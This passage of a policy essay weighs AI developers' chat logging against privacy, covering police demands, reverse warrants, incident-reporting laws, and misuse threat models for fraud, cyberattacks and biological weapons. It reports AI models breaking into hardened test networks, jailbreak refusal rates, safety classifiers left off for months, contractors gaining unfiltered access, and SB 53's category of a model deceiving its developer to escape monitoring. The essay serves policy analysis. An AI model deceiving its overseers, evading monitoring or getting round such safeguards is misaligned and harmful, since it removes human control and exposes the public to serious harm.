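| Emergency | 10 (1) | 28 | 0 |

Demands to OpenAI for users' conversations nearly doubled in six months, and demands for account details almost tripled. The numbers are still small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. If OpenAI continues to make more than 200 referrals a quarter, it will voluntarily report users to the police more than twice as often as the police ask it for conversations. The table leaves out secret national security demands, which OpenAI is allowed to report only in broad ranges (0 to 249 for late 2025).

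In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed the second account to the police, but they still sought a court order in March for data about both accounts. *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (CFJC Today, 2026) reports that the police told the court OpenAI was not under investigation. Other authorities have had less success, and OpenAI refused to give the shooter's chat history to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

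Anthropic encourages agencies to request its business customers' data directly from those customers. Investigators may have no alternative once the customers hold the logs, as they can under the new monitoring systems described earlier. A request works if the customer is willing to help, such as a bank helping to trace a thief. If the customer is the suspect, a request would warn it, so officers would need to seize the records before it could delete them.

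### Searching for a prompt instead of a person

With a reverse warrant, investigators give a company some text and require it to identify who typed it, whereas with an ordinary warrant they name an account and request what its owner typed. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* mentions the first known federal reverse warrant of this kind, which required OpenAI to use prompts to identify an unknown user.

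The number of innocent people exposed by such a search depends on the prompt. If a blackmailer's letter contains a strange invented story, perhaps only one person in the world asked a chatbot for it. But thousands may have asked which poisons are hard to detect, most of them readers or writers of crime novels, and a search for that question would give the police all their names.

It is unclear how OpenAI handles these demands. Its policy requires requests to "unambiguously identify" the accounts concerned, which a reverse warrant cannot do. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2025) asks how the company will apply that rule, how far back it can search, and whether free and paid accounts differ.

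EFF wants AI companies to fight such warrants in court. It says people would be afraid to type prompts such as "how to get abortion pills" or "how to escape an abusive relationship" if the police could search for everyone who had typed them. A 2026 article from Stanford CIS describes the legal scholar Paul Ohm's argument that American communications law probably does not authorise reverse searches and that they probably violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

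In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, a case about a warrant for the location data of everyone near a crime. The decision does not mention AI, but *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) argues that the ruling weakens the government's claim that people give up their privacy in whatever they type into a company's system.

### Twenty million conversations

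Private litigants can demand chats too. The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI had already led a court to stop the company from deleting chats. In December 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, nearly all of them from people who had nothing to do with the case. Within three months, according to Christakis, the demand had grown to 108 million.

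These conversations were de-identified, meaning OpenAI had to remove details that could identify the users. De-identification protects someone who asked for a lasagne recipe better than someone who described a rare illness, a small employer and a divorce in one conversation, because those details together may identify the person even without a name.

Christakis adds that the same thing can happen in an ordinary divorce or employment dispute, where one person can demand the other's chats. Altman has called for an "AI privilege" like the confidentiality of talking to a lawyer or doctor. Current law does not provide one, as *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* discusses. Such a privilege could keep a chat out of a divorce case while still letting the developer look for misuse. It would not protect the chat from a hacker, and legislators would have to decide whether it stopped the developer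 from reporting the chat to the police.

Defenders of logging have to acknowledge this case as one of its drawbacks. OpenAI had stored the conversations to provide its service and look for abuse, and a court used them for a different purpose.

### What developers must report

Laws on reporting AI incidents are new, and they mostly concern disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of a model or loss of control over it if someone dies or is injured as a result. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

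SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers similar incidents but sets a shorter deadline for reporting them.

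The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents", which can include a single death that a model caused indirectly. A voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act sets reporting deadlines and gives companies a recognised way to comply.

| Rule | When the company must report | Does it have to look? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident; within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for identifying incidents, but have no general duty to read chats |
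| RAISE Act (New York) | Within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | It must "keep track of" serious incidents; the Act does not prescribe how |
| EU code of practice | First report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | It commits to methods of finding incidents, which can include checking police and media reports |
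| US law on CSAM | As soon as reasonably possible after learning of apparent CSAM | No |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to call the Canadian police in June 2025, even if they had all applied there. Nobody had yet been hurt, and the rules do not count a flagged conversation as an incident. Even after the attack, the number of victims would have fallen well short of SB 53's threshold. The Cambodian task scam and the Telegram image-abuse bots would fall outside the American AI laws too. A regulator who relied on the reports these rules require would learn little about everyday misuse.

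American CSAM law, which covers a much more common crime, requires providers to report any apparent CSAM they find to NCMEC, the national clearinghouse, but explicitly leaves them free not to search for it. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, explains that keeping searches voluntary helps the law survive constitutional challenges. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that searches on government orders may count as the government's agent. One appeals court therefore held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

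OpenAI searches for child sexual abuse material and made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its police referrals in the following quarter. Analysts can recognise much of this material from the image itself, and once they have, the company must report it. When someone threatens violence, OpenAI has to guess what they will do, and it isn't required to report its guess.

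A company that monitors less will find fewer incidents to report. De Mello Barreto warns that a duty to report may even discourage companies from looking for misuse. If ten serious incidents occur at each of two developers, and one finds eight while the other finds one, the more careful developer will appear eight times as dangerous. Regulators should therefore ask each company to report how it monitors for misuse and how much of its traffic it cannot examine, along with its incident count.

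Checking police and media reports, as the EU's code suggests, can reveal some incidents that monitoring missed. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account this way, by looking up a name reported in the news. It could do so because it still had the account in its records and could connect it to her. Meta could not do the same for someone who had used Incognito Chat.

### Does not knowing protect a company?

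Christakis and Swire argue that a provider that cannot read its users' chats gains legal protection as well as the users' trust. Many lawsuits against AI companies depend on what the company knew. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to a flag, a review and a disputed decision because OpenAI monitored its users. Closer monitoring creates more evidence for anyone who later sues the company. If Van Rootselaar had used a chat that OpenAI could not read, nobody could have accused the company of ignoring a warning from its own staff.

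That gives companies a bad incentive, though Tumbler Ridge is an imperfect example. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of looking at the account and then doing nothing. A company that had promptly referred the account would have had a good answer. A company that monitors risks having to defend every judgement it makes about the cases it finds, including the many in which it decides to do nothing.

Plaintiffs can also argue that a company should have known its product was dangerous. Christakis and Swire expect accountability to move to the design stage, when the company chooses what its model refuses and its classifiers block. Courts could examine those decisions without seeing anyone's conversation. They could ask whether the company tested the model with users who described violent plans, what the tests found, and whether it released the model anyway. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies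 partly on such a theory, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and failing to warn users of its dangers.

Design duties would suit Incognito Chat well, because its safeguards have to work without human help. They would also apply to a company that chose not to monitor for fear of being sued. But a plaintiff would still need the missing conversation to prove that the model contributed to a particular death. Design duties are therefore easier for a regulator to enforce before anyone is hurt than for a family to use in court afterwards.

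The loss of knowledge would also affect oversight. Christakis and Swire point out that a company that cannot read chats will make fewer referrals, so the totals in its transparency reports will fall. A reader could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

### Are the police going dark?

Police agencies have complained since the 1990s that encryption leaves them "going dark", meaning that even with a warrant they can't collect anything readable. Christakis and Swire expect them to make the same complaint about AI chats, and to cite Tumbler Ridge as a case where Incognito Chat would have prevented anyone from seeing the evidence.

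Swire has long argued that the police are in a "golden age of surveillance". Phones record where people go, companies keep metadata about whom they contact, cameras can recognise faces, and many cloud backups remain readable. Investigators who lose access to one kind of conversation still have far more information than they had before smartphones.

The evidence in Tumbler Ridge supports that argument up to a point. Cameras recorded the shooting at the school. According to CJDC-TV, officers found items including an iPhone, two laptops, a video camera and a memory card at the family's home, but they collected them after eight people were dead. Location records and seized devices are most useful once the police have a suspect. In June 2025 OpenAI had given the police no reason to look for one, and it could have done so only through a referral.

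The two sides are partly answering different questions. Swire's argument is strong for solving past crimes, though less so when the offence consists almost entirely of a conversation. But when someone plans an attack alone, their chats may be the only early warning, and more location data will not replace them. How much this warning matters depends on how often a company recognises it and acts on it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

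Christakis and Swire also ask whether AI chats deserve different treatment from messages between people. Governments can reasonably expect more from a company whose own product is giving the advice. But users have much the same privacy at stake in both cases, and they may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend. The company's role in the conversation is a good reason to hold Meta responsible for how its model behaves, but a weaker reason to make it keep a copy of everything users tell it.

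### Borrowing from wiretap and banking law

Some proposals would replace the companies' private rules with ones modelled on existing surveillance law. American wiretap law lets a judge authorise the police to listen to a suspect for up to 30 days at a time if ordinary methods have failed or are unlikely to work. A similar law for AI would let a judge order a developer to start recording one account, while everyone else's chats followed the normal rules. This would work for accounts with zero data retention, because their text still reaches the developer.

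Such an order would not work on Incognito Chat as currently built. Meta cannot tell from its servers which request is Ana's, and the software that can read it has to match a public log. To record only her, Meta would have to change the app on her phone or redesign the system for everyone. A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build networks that can be wiretapped, but it does not require them to decrypt messages they have no key for. Extending the wiretap requirement to encrypted AI chats would mean banning this design.

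Another objection is that a means of access the police can use is also valuable to foreign spies, particularly if it leads to people's conversations with an AI. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

De Mello Barreto examines a second model, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. It requires banks to record their customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records and because the rules covered specific kinds of transactions. A similar law for AI might require developers to record attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and to report the most serious ones.

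Reportable activity is harder to define for AI developers than for banks. Banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, but no similar threshold separates a virologist's question from a terrorist's. Banks must also report activity that looks suspicious, which is closer to what an AI developer would have to do. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in 2023, partly because a bank risks a penalty for missing a criminal but seldom faces consequences for reporting an honest customer. AI developers would have the same incentive to report doubtful cases. Some bank customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid being reported, and an attacker could similarly split a dangerous question among several accounts.

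De Mello Barreto recognises that chats reveal more than bank records. Since upholding the banking law, the Supreme Court has given more protection to digital records that expose a great deal about someone's life, including their phone's location history. A law requiring developers to monitor everyone's chats might therefore fail in court. To reduce that risk, he suggests searching only for a few catastrophic dangers, banning the bulk transfer of unflagged conversations, and deleting records after a fixed time. Under his proposal, the police could not use what they found to prosecute lesser crimes, an independent board would watch for wider use, and people could sue if someone misused their data.

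EFF's warning applies even to this careful version, because once a company stores data about its users, governments and litigants will eventually ask for it. A legislature can relax the limits on using stored chats after the next attack, and the chats will still be there. De Mello Barreto answers that companies already monitor and disclose under their own policies, so clear legal limits could give users more privacy than they have now. That argument is persuasive for an ordinary chatbot, which is already monitored, but much less so as a reason to extend monitoring to services that have managed without storing anything.

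## What does this mean for more dangerous capabilities?

A misuse threat model describes who might misuse an AI model, what it would enable them to do, the steps between its answer and harm, and where someone could prevent or notice each step. Suppose a criminal wants to extort money from a hospital but doesn't know how to break into its network. A model that finds security flaws could help with that, but the criminal would still have to get in, copy patient records and collect a ransom. The model's developer could refuse to help or notice a run of suspicious requests, the hospital could fix the flaw or spot the intruder, and the police could trace the payment. If the developer can't read the requests, the hospital and the police could still intervene.

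Developers use threat models to decide which safeguards a new model needs. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's approach to chemical and biological weapons, describes CB-1, in which a model helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, produce a known weapon. CB-2 covers new kinds of weapon, where Anthropic worries more about teams that already include experts. A novice is likely to depend on a commercial chatbot, which somebody may be monitoring. A government laboratory can hire specialists and run its own models, so AI developers may never see its work.

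### Fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons

| | Mass fraud | Serious cyberattack | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions with a model | Often thousands, because every target needs messages | Dozens to many thousands, often by AI agents | Uncertain: perhaps weeks of questions, perhaps one crucial answer |
| Who could report it | The targets, sometimes before they pay | The victim, if it notices the intruder | Possibly a supplier or colleague; otherwise nobody until people fall ill |
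| Time to respond | Days to months | Hours to weeks | Perhaps months during preparation, very little after release |
| Severity | Serious for each victim, and large in total | From one company to essential services | Potentially a pandemic |
| Checks that don't need the AI chat | User reports, warnings, payment checks | Software fixes, monitoring of the victim's network | Checks on DNA orders, disease surveillance |

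Fraud produces a steady supply of complaints. In 2024 the FBI's internet crime centre received 859,532 complaints about online crime of all kinds, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. A company can test its detection software on thousands of earlier scams, and if it discovers a new one after 50 of 500 targets have paid, it can still protect the other 450. Nobody has a comparable collection of engineered pandemics, and the first one might do more damage than decades of fraud. Finding the culprit's chats afterwards could help the police, but it wouldn't protect people already infected.

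Fraud is also easier to find because it involves so many requests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of Anthropic's report, lists how much of its staff's AI use the company monitors. For one kind of traffic, the software examined only 0.2% of requests, and all the cyber incidents that worried the company occurred in that traffic. If a developer checked its customers' requests at random at the same rate, it would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one of a scammer's 2,000 requests, but only a 6% chance of seeing at least one of an attacker's 30, and a 0.2% chance of seeing a dangerous question asked only once.

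### Attacks that take hours

The victim of a cyberattack can usually respond, but has less and less time to do so. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder test. The Zero Energy network has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

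*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AISI test that its designers spent five months on. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

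AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop the models, and a setup error gave them some extra access. The result therefore shows what someone might do with a stolen or unprotected copy, not what a ChatGPT user can do. In a real company, a security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours. Irregular's outside test, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives some reason to think so. The score on finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but the score on evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%.

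Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI nevertheless puts the model at the "Critical" level of its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this level as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. In OpenAI's own tests, the model broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". The disagreement matters most to the best-defended organisations, which do not include most hospitals.

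Criminals are already moving quickly with weaker models. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes suspected ShinyHunters members who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An associate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of that work. An AI developer that reviewed suspicious accounts once a week would have found both attacks too late.

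Monitoring can still help if it is fast enough. Anthropic caught several attacks that used stolen logins, but only by comparing many requests over time, according to ai.rud.is. By January 2027, Anthropic wants a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, though such a system would still need stored text.

### How much a model helps with biology

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, because it could give specific advice that saved even experts a lot of time. But advice is only part of the work. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) mentions that the company's August report cites a study of 2025 models that found a "1.42x uplift". The study appears to be a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Of those who could use AI models,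 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The models seemed to help somewhat with individual tasks, but the results were also consistent with no benefit. The trial is good evidence that people with little experience struggled in the laboratory even with AI, but weak evidence about models released a year later.

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon used to be a model that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and is now a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company thinks its models may meet the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic rates the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty.

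The August report also roughly estimates this risk, using figures that thezvi quotes. For each group that might want such a weapon, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance of an attempt, a 1–10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. Ten such groups would bring the total to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range thezvi reports.

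thezvi finds the estimates too low, particularly for governments that believe they could succeed and for accidental releases. Even the existing range leaves a lot open. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If that means $200 billion, a risk of 1 in 50 per decade would cost $40 billion a year on average, more than twice the online crime losses that people reported to the FBI. At 1 in 20,000, it would cost about $100 million. Nobody can say from these figures which problem is larger on average, but in almost every year the cost of the biological one would be zero, so a developer could have poor safeguards for a long time without finding out.

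Anthropic's September report describes actors who tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and WDBO, a Florida radio station, mentions a request for help making a virus more harmful. These requests show that monitoring can catch some biological misuse, but they don't show how many of the people behind them could have built anything.

Whether logs can help depends partly on how many conversations a would-be attacker needs. Anthropic argues that serious help would require sustained use over weeks. If so, a developer with stored conversations could notice the pattern, much as it might notice a cyberattack. thezvi agrees that long use is probably more dangerous, but objects that a capable group may be stuck on one or two problems. A single answer could then be enough, and the developer would have to refuse to give it when asked. The available evidence doesn't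 settle this, so a developer would be unwise to rely on either assumption alone.

### Eleven months without a filter

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers designed to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the classifiers and the recording of anything they would have flagged.

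Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could use Claude Sonnet 5 to search them for harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's teams had written 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

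This is a better argument for keeping text than most cases in which logs were used to catch a criminal. A filter failed without anyone noticing, and Anthropic could check what had happened only because it had kept the conversations. However, the review came after the fact. If a contractor had obtained dangerous instructions in June 2025, Anthropic would have learned of it months later, and only if the second model detected the problem. The company concluded that there are probably similar failures it doesn't know about.

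### Refusals and restricted access

When a single successful misuse could be catastrophic, developers have to rely mainly on safeguards that act before the answer appears. To prevent biological misuse, Anthropic uses classifiers that block answers in real time, limits who can get exemptions from them, and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. In October the company announced that an automated system had done at least as well as the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with its public contests. The system took one or two days, while the contests had taken weeks or months. Faster testing lets Anthropic fix weaknesses sooner, but outsiders with capable models may also search for them faster. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't guarantee how well its protections will work against future attackers.

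OpenAI has trained its newer models to refuse more reliably. On a set of attempts to trick GPT-6 Astra into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and a separate classifier may block an answer that the model should have refused. But the calculation shows why a refusal is more useful when the developer remembers the previous nine. OpenAI already makes Astra more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It can do this only if it keeps some record of what those accounts have done.

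The companies also restrict who may use the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI first gave advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited number of partners for defensive work. Restricting access needs much less surveillance than reading chats. A developer can check that a customer is a hospital's security team and then store none of its prompts. It can't make that check in a service like Incognito Chat, which hides users' identities as well as their prompts.

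The vetting still has to be good. In the contractor case, outside vendors chose the people, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a novice with dangerous intentions. In a separate incident in April 2026, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Restrictions can also shut out honest users, such as a small laboratory or an independent security researcher with a good reason to use the model but no large institution to vouch for them. OpenAI admits that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

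### Three chances to catch an attempt

An invented example shows how much the loss of logs could matter. Suppose someone planning a serious attack has a 50% chance of attracting attention through an AI developer's logs, a 20% chance through reports from people they message, and a 40% chance through suspicious purchases. If the three chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

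1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6) = 76%.

Without the AI logs it is

1 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 52%.

The share of attempts that escape all detection therefore doubles, from 24% to 48%.

Assuming that the checks are independent is optimistic, because someone who is careful about one thing is usually careful about others. Suppose half of the attackers are careless and half careful, while each check still catches the same share of attackers overall.

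| Attackers | AI logs | Message reports | Purchases | At least one | Without logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 50% | 20% | 40% | 76% | 52% |
| Careless half | 90% | 36% | 72% | 98% | 82% |
| Careful half | 10% | 4% | 8% | 21% | 12% |
| Both halves together | 50% | 20% | 40% | 59% | 47% |

The three checks now catch 59% of attempts instead of 76%, and the logs add 12 percentage points instead of 24. Most of the people they miss are careful. Catching the careless half would still prevent a great deal of harm from fraud, but for a biological attack, the careful attackers may be the most likely to succeed, so a high average can be misleading. The total could also be higher than 76% if one check tends to catch the people another misses.

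An attacker can also choose a route with fewer checks. For someone who uses a model that no developer can monitor, the chance of being caught falls from the original 76% to 52%. If they also work alone and tell nobody, only the 40% chance from purchases remains. Better logs would not help catch this person, but a purchase check that worked 80% of the time would double the chance of catching them.

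### Models that run in private

Open-weight models are the most important way around developers' monitoring, and users can also train away the models' refusals. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or stop someone from misusing it by closing their account.

Restrictions on commercial models therefore delay dangerous capabilities more than they prevent them, and the length of the delay is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated that the gap had averaged about three months since 2023. The two estimates used different methods, and good scores on public tests may exaggerate how well a model handles unfamiliar work. According to ai.rud.is, an openly available Chinese model, GLM 5.3, already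 equals Claude Mythos 5, but the site offers no test results to support this.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models trail by three to 12 months, one of similar ability would appear between December 2026 and September 2027. Defenders can use that time to repair software. Anthropic's models found 10,000 critical flaws in a month under Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, though somebody still has to fix each one. There are fewer quick fixes in biology. A software company can send out an update in days, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, make and give to people.

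Commercial models can also help private ones catch up. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, and the new model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original safeguards. Anthropic counts an unauthorised distillation attempt as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the other model on risky tasks. Monitoring is well suited to detecting misuse on this scale, so it could slow the spread of private models even though it can't cover how people use them.

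Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of an open model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training, with little effect on the models' other abilities. The models resisted considerable further training on the missing subject, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The approach is promising for future models but doesn't change those already in circulation.

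### Checking orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and find out who the customer is and why they want the DNA. These checks work the same way whether the customer got advice from a logged chatbot, an encrypted one, a model running on their own computer or a textbook.

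Suppliers of genetic sequences can also handle false alarms better than a chatbot can. If a vaccine researcher orders a sequence that matches a dangerous virus, the supplier has the researcher's name and address and can hold the order while it asks questions. A chatbot has to respond within seconds, often to someone it knows little about.

The main weakness of DNA synthesis screening is that not every supplier does it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen both orders and customers, but suppliers outside it may not. In 2024 the White House published rules that were meant to make federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing those rules. Screening software also needs updating. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that screening tools had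 missed some toxins redesigned with AI. The team had worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing. Some dangerous work may not involve ordering DNA, so screening can't replace safeguards on the models.

Screening doesn't have to expose everyone's research either. SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation, uses cryptography to compare orders with its list of dangerous sequences without learning what the customer ordered. The system only has to determine whether a sequence resembles something on the list.

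Cyberattacks and fraud have no equivalent of the DNA supplier. For cyberattacks, the nearest substitute is the target's own security, which also works whichever model the attacker used.

### Encryption as a defence

The same capabilities that make monitoring attractive also make encryption more valuable. In December 2024, after the Salt Typhoon hackers broke into American phone companies, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. With E2EE, someone who breaks into a messaging company's servers can't read the messages there and has to attack people's devices or accounts instead, which is usually slower.

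AI increases the damage a stolen archive can do. The hackers whom Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard took email from at least eight organisations and used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Human spies would have needed a long time to read that much, but a model can quickly search it for a debt, an affair or a password, then write a convincing message to each person. Encryption limits how many people a single break-in can expose, though it would not have stopped everything these hackers did, because they also infected devices and took over WhatsApp accounts.

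An AI developer's logs are also an attractive target for hackers. They can contain unreleased software, descriptions of security flaws and people's medical problems. If the developer keeps flagged conversations about weapons longer than others, it may be storing some of the most dangerous answers its models have given. Anthropic designed the security around its models' parameters to resist criminals and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated government hackers, and it believes that no leading developer can yet stop them. A developer that can't promise to keep its most valuable files safe from these hackers shouldn't promise that its logs are safe from them.

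These dangers are a good reason to keep logs only briefly, and only for the models that could do the most harm. They are an even better reason to leave encrypted messaging alone, because reading more messages would probably help little. In the example with three independent chances, the 20% from messaging comes from user reports, which E2EE still allows. If abolishing E2EE doubled this to 40%, the share of attempts caught would rise from 76% to 82%, and billions of people would lose protection from hackers. Doubling the 40% chance from purchases instead would raise the share caught to 92%, without anyone reading a private message.
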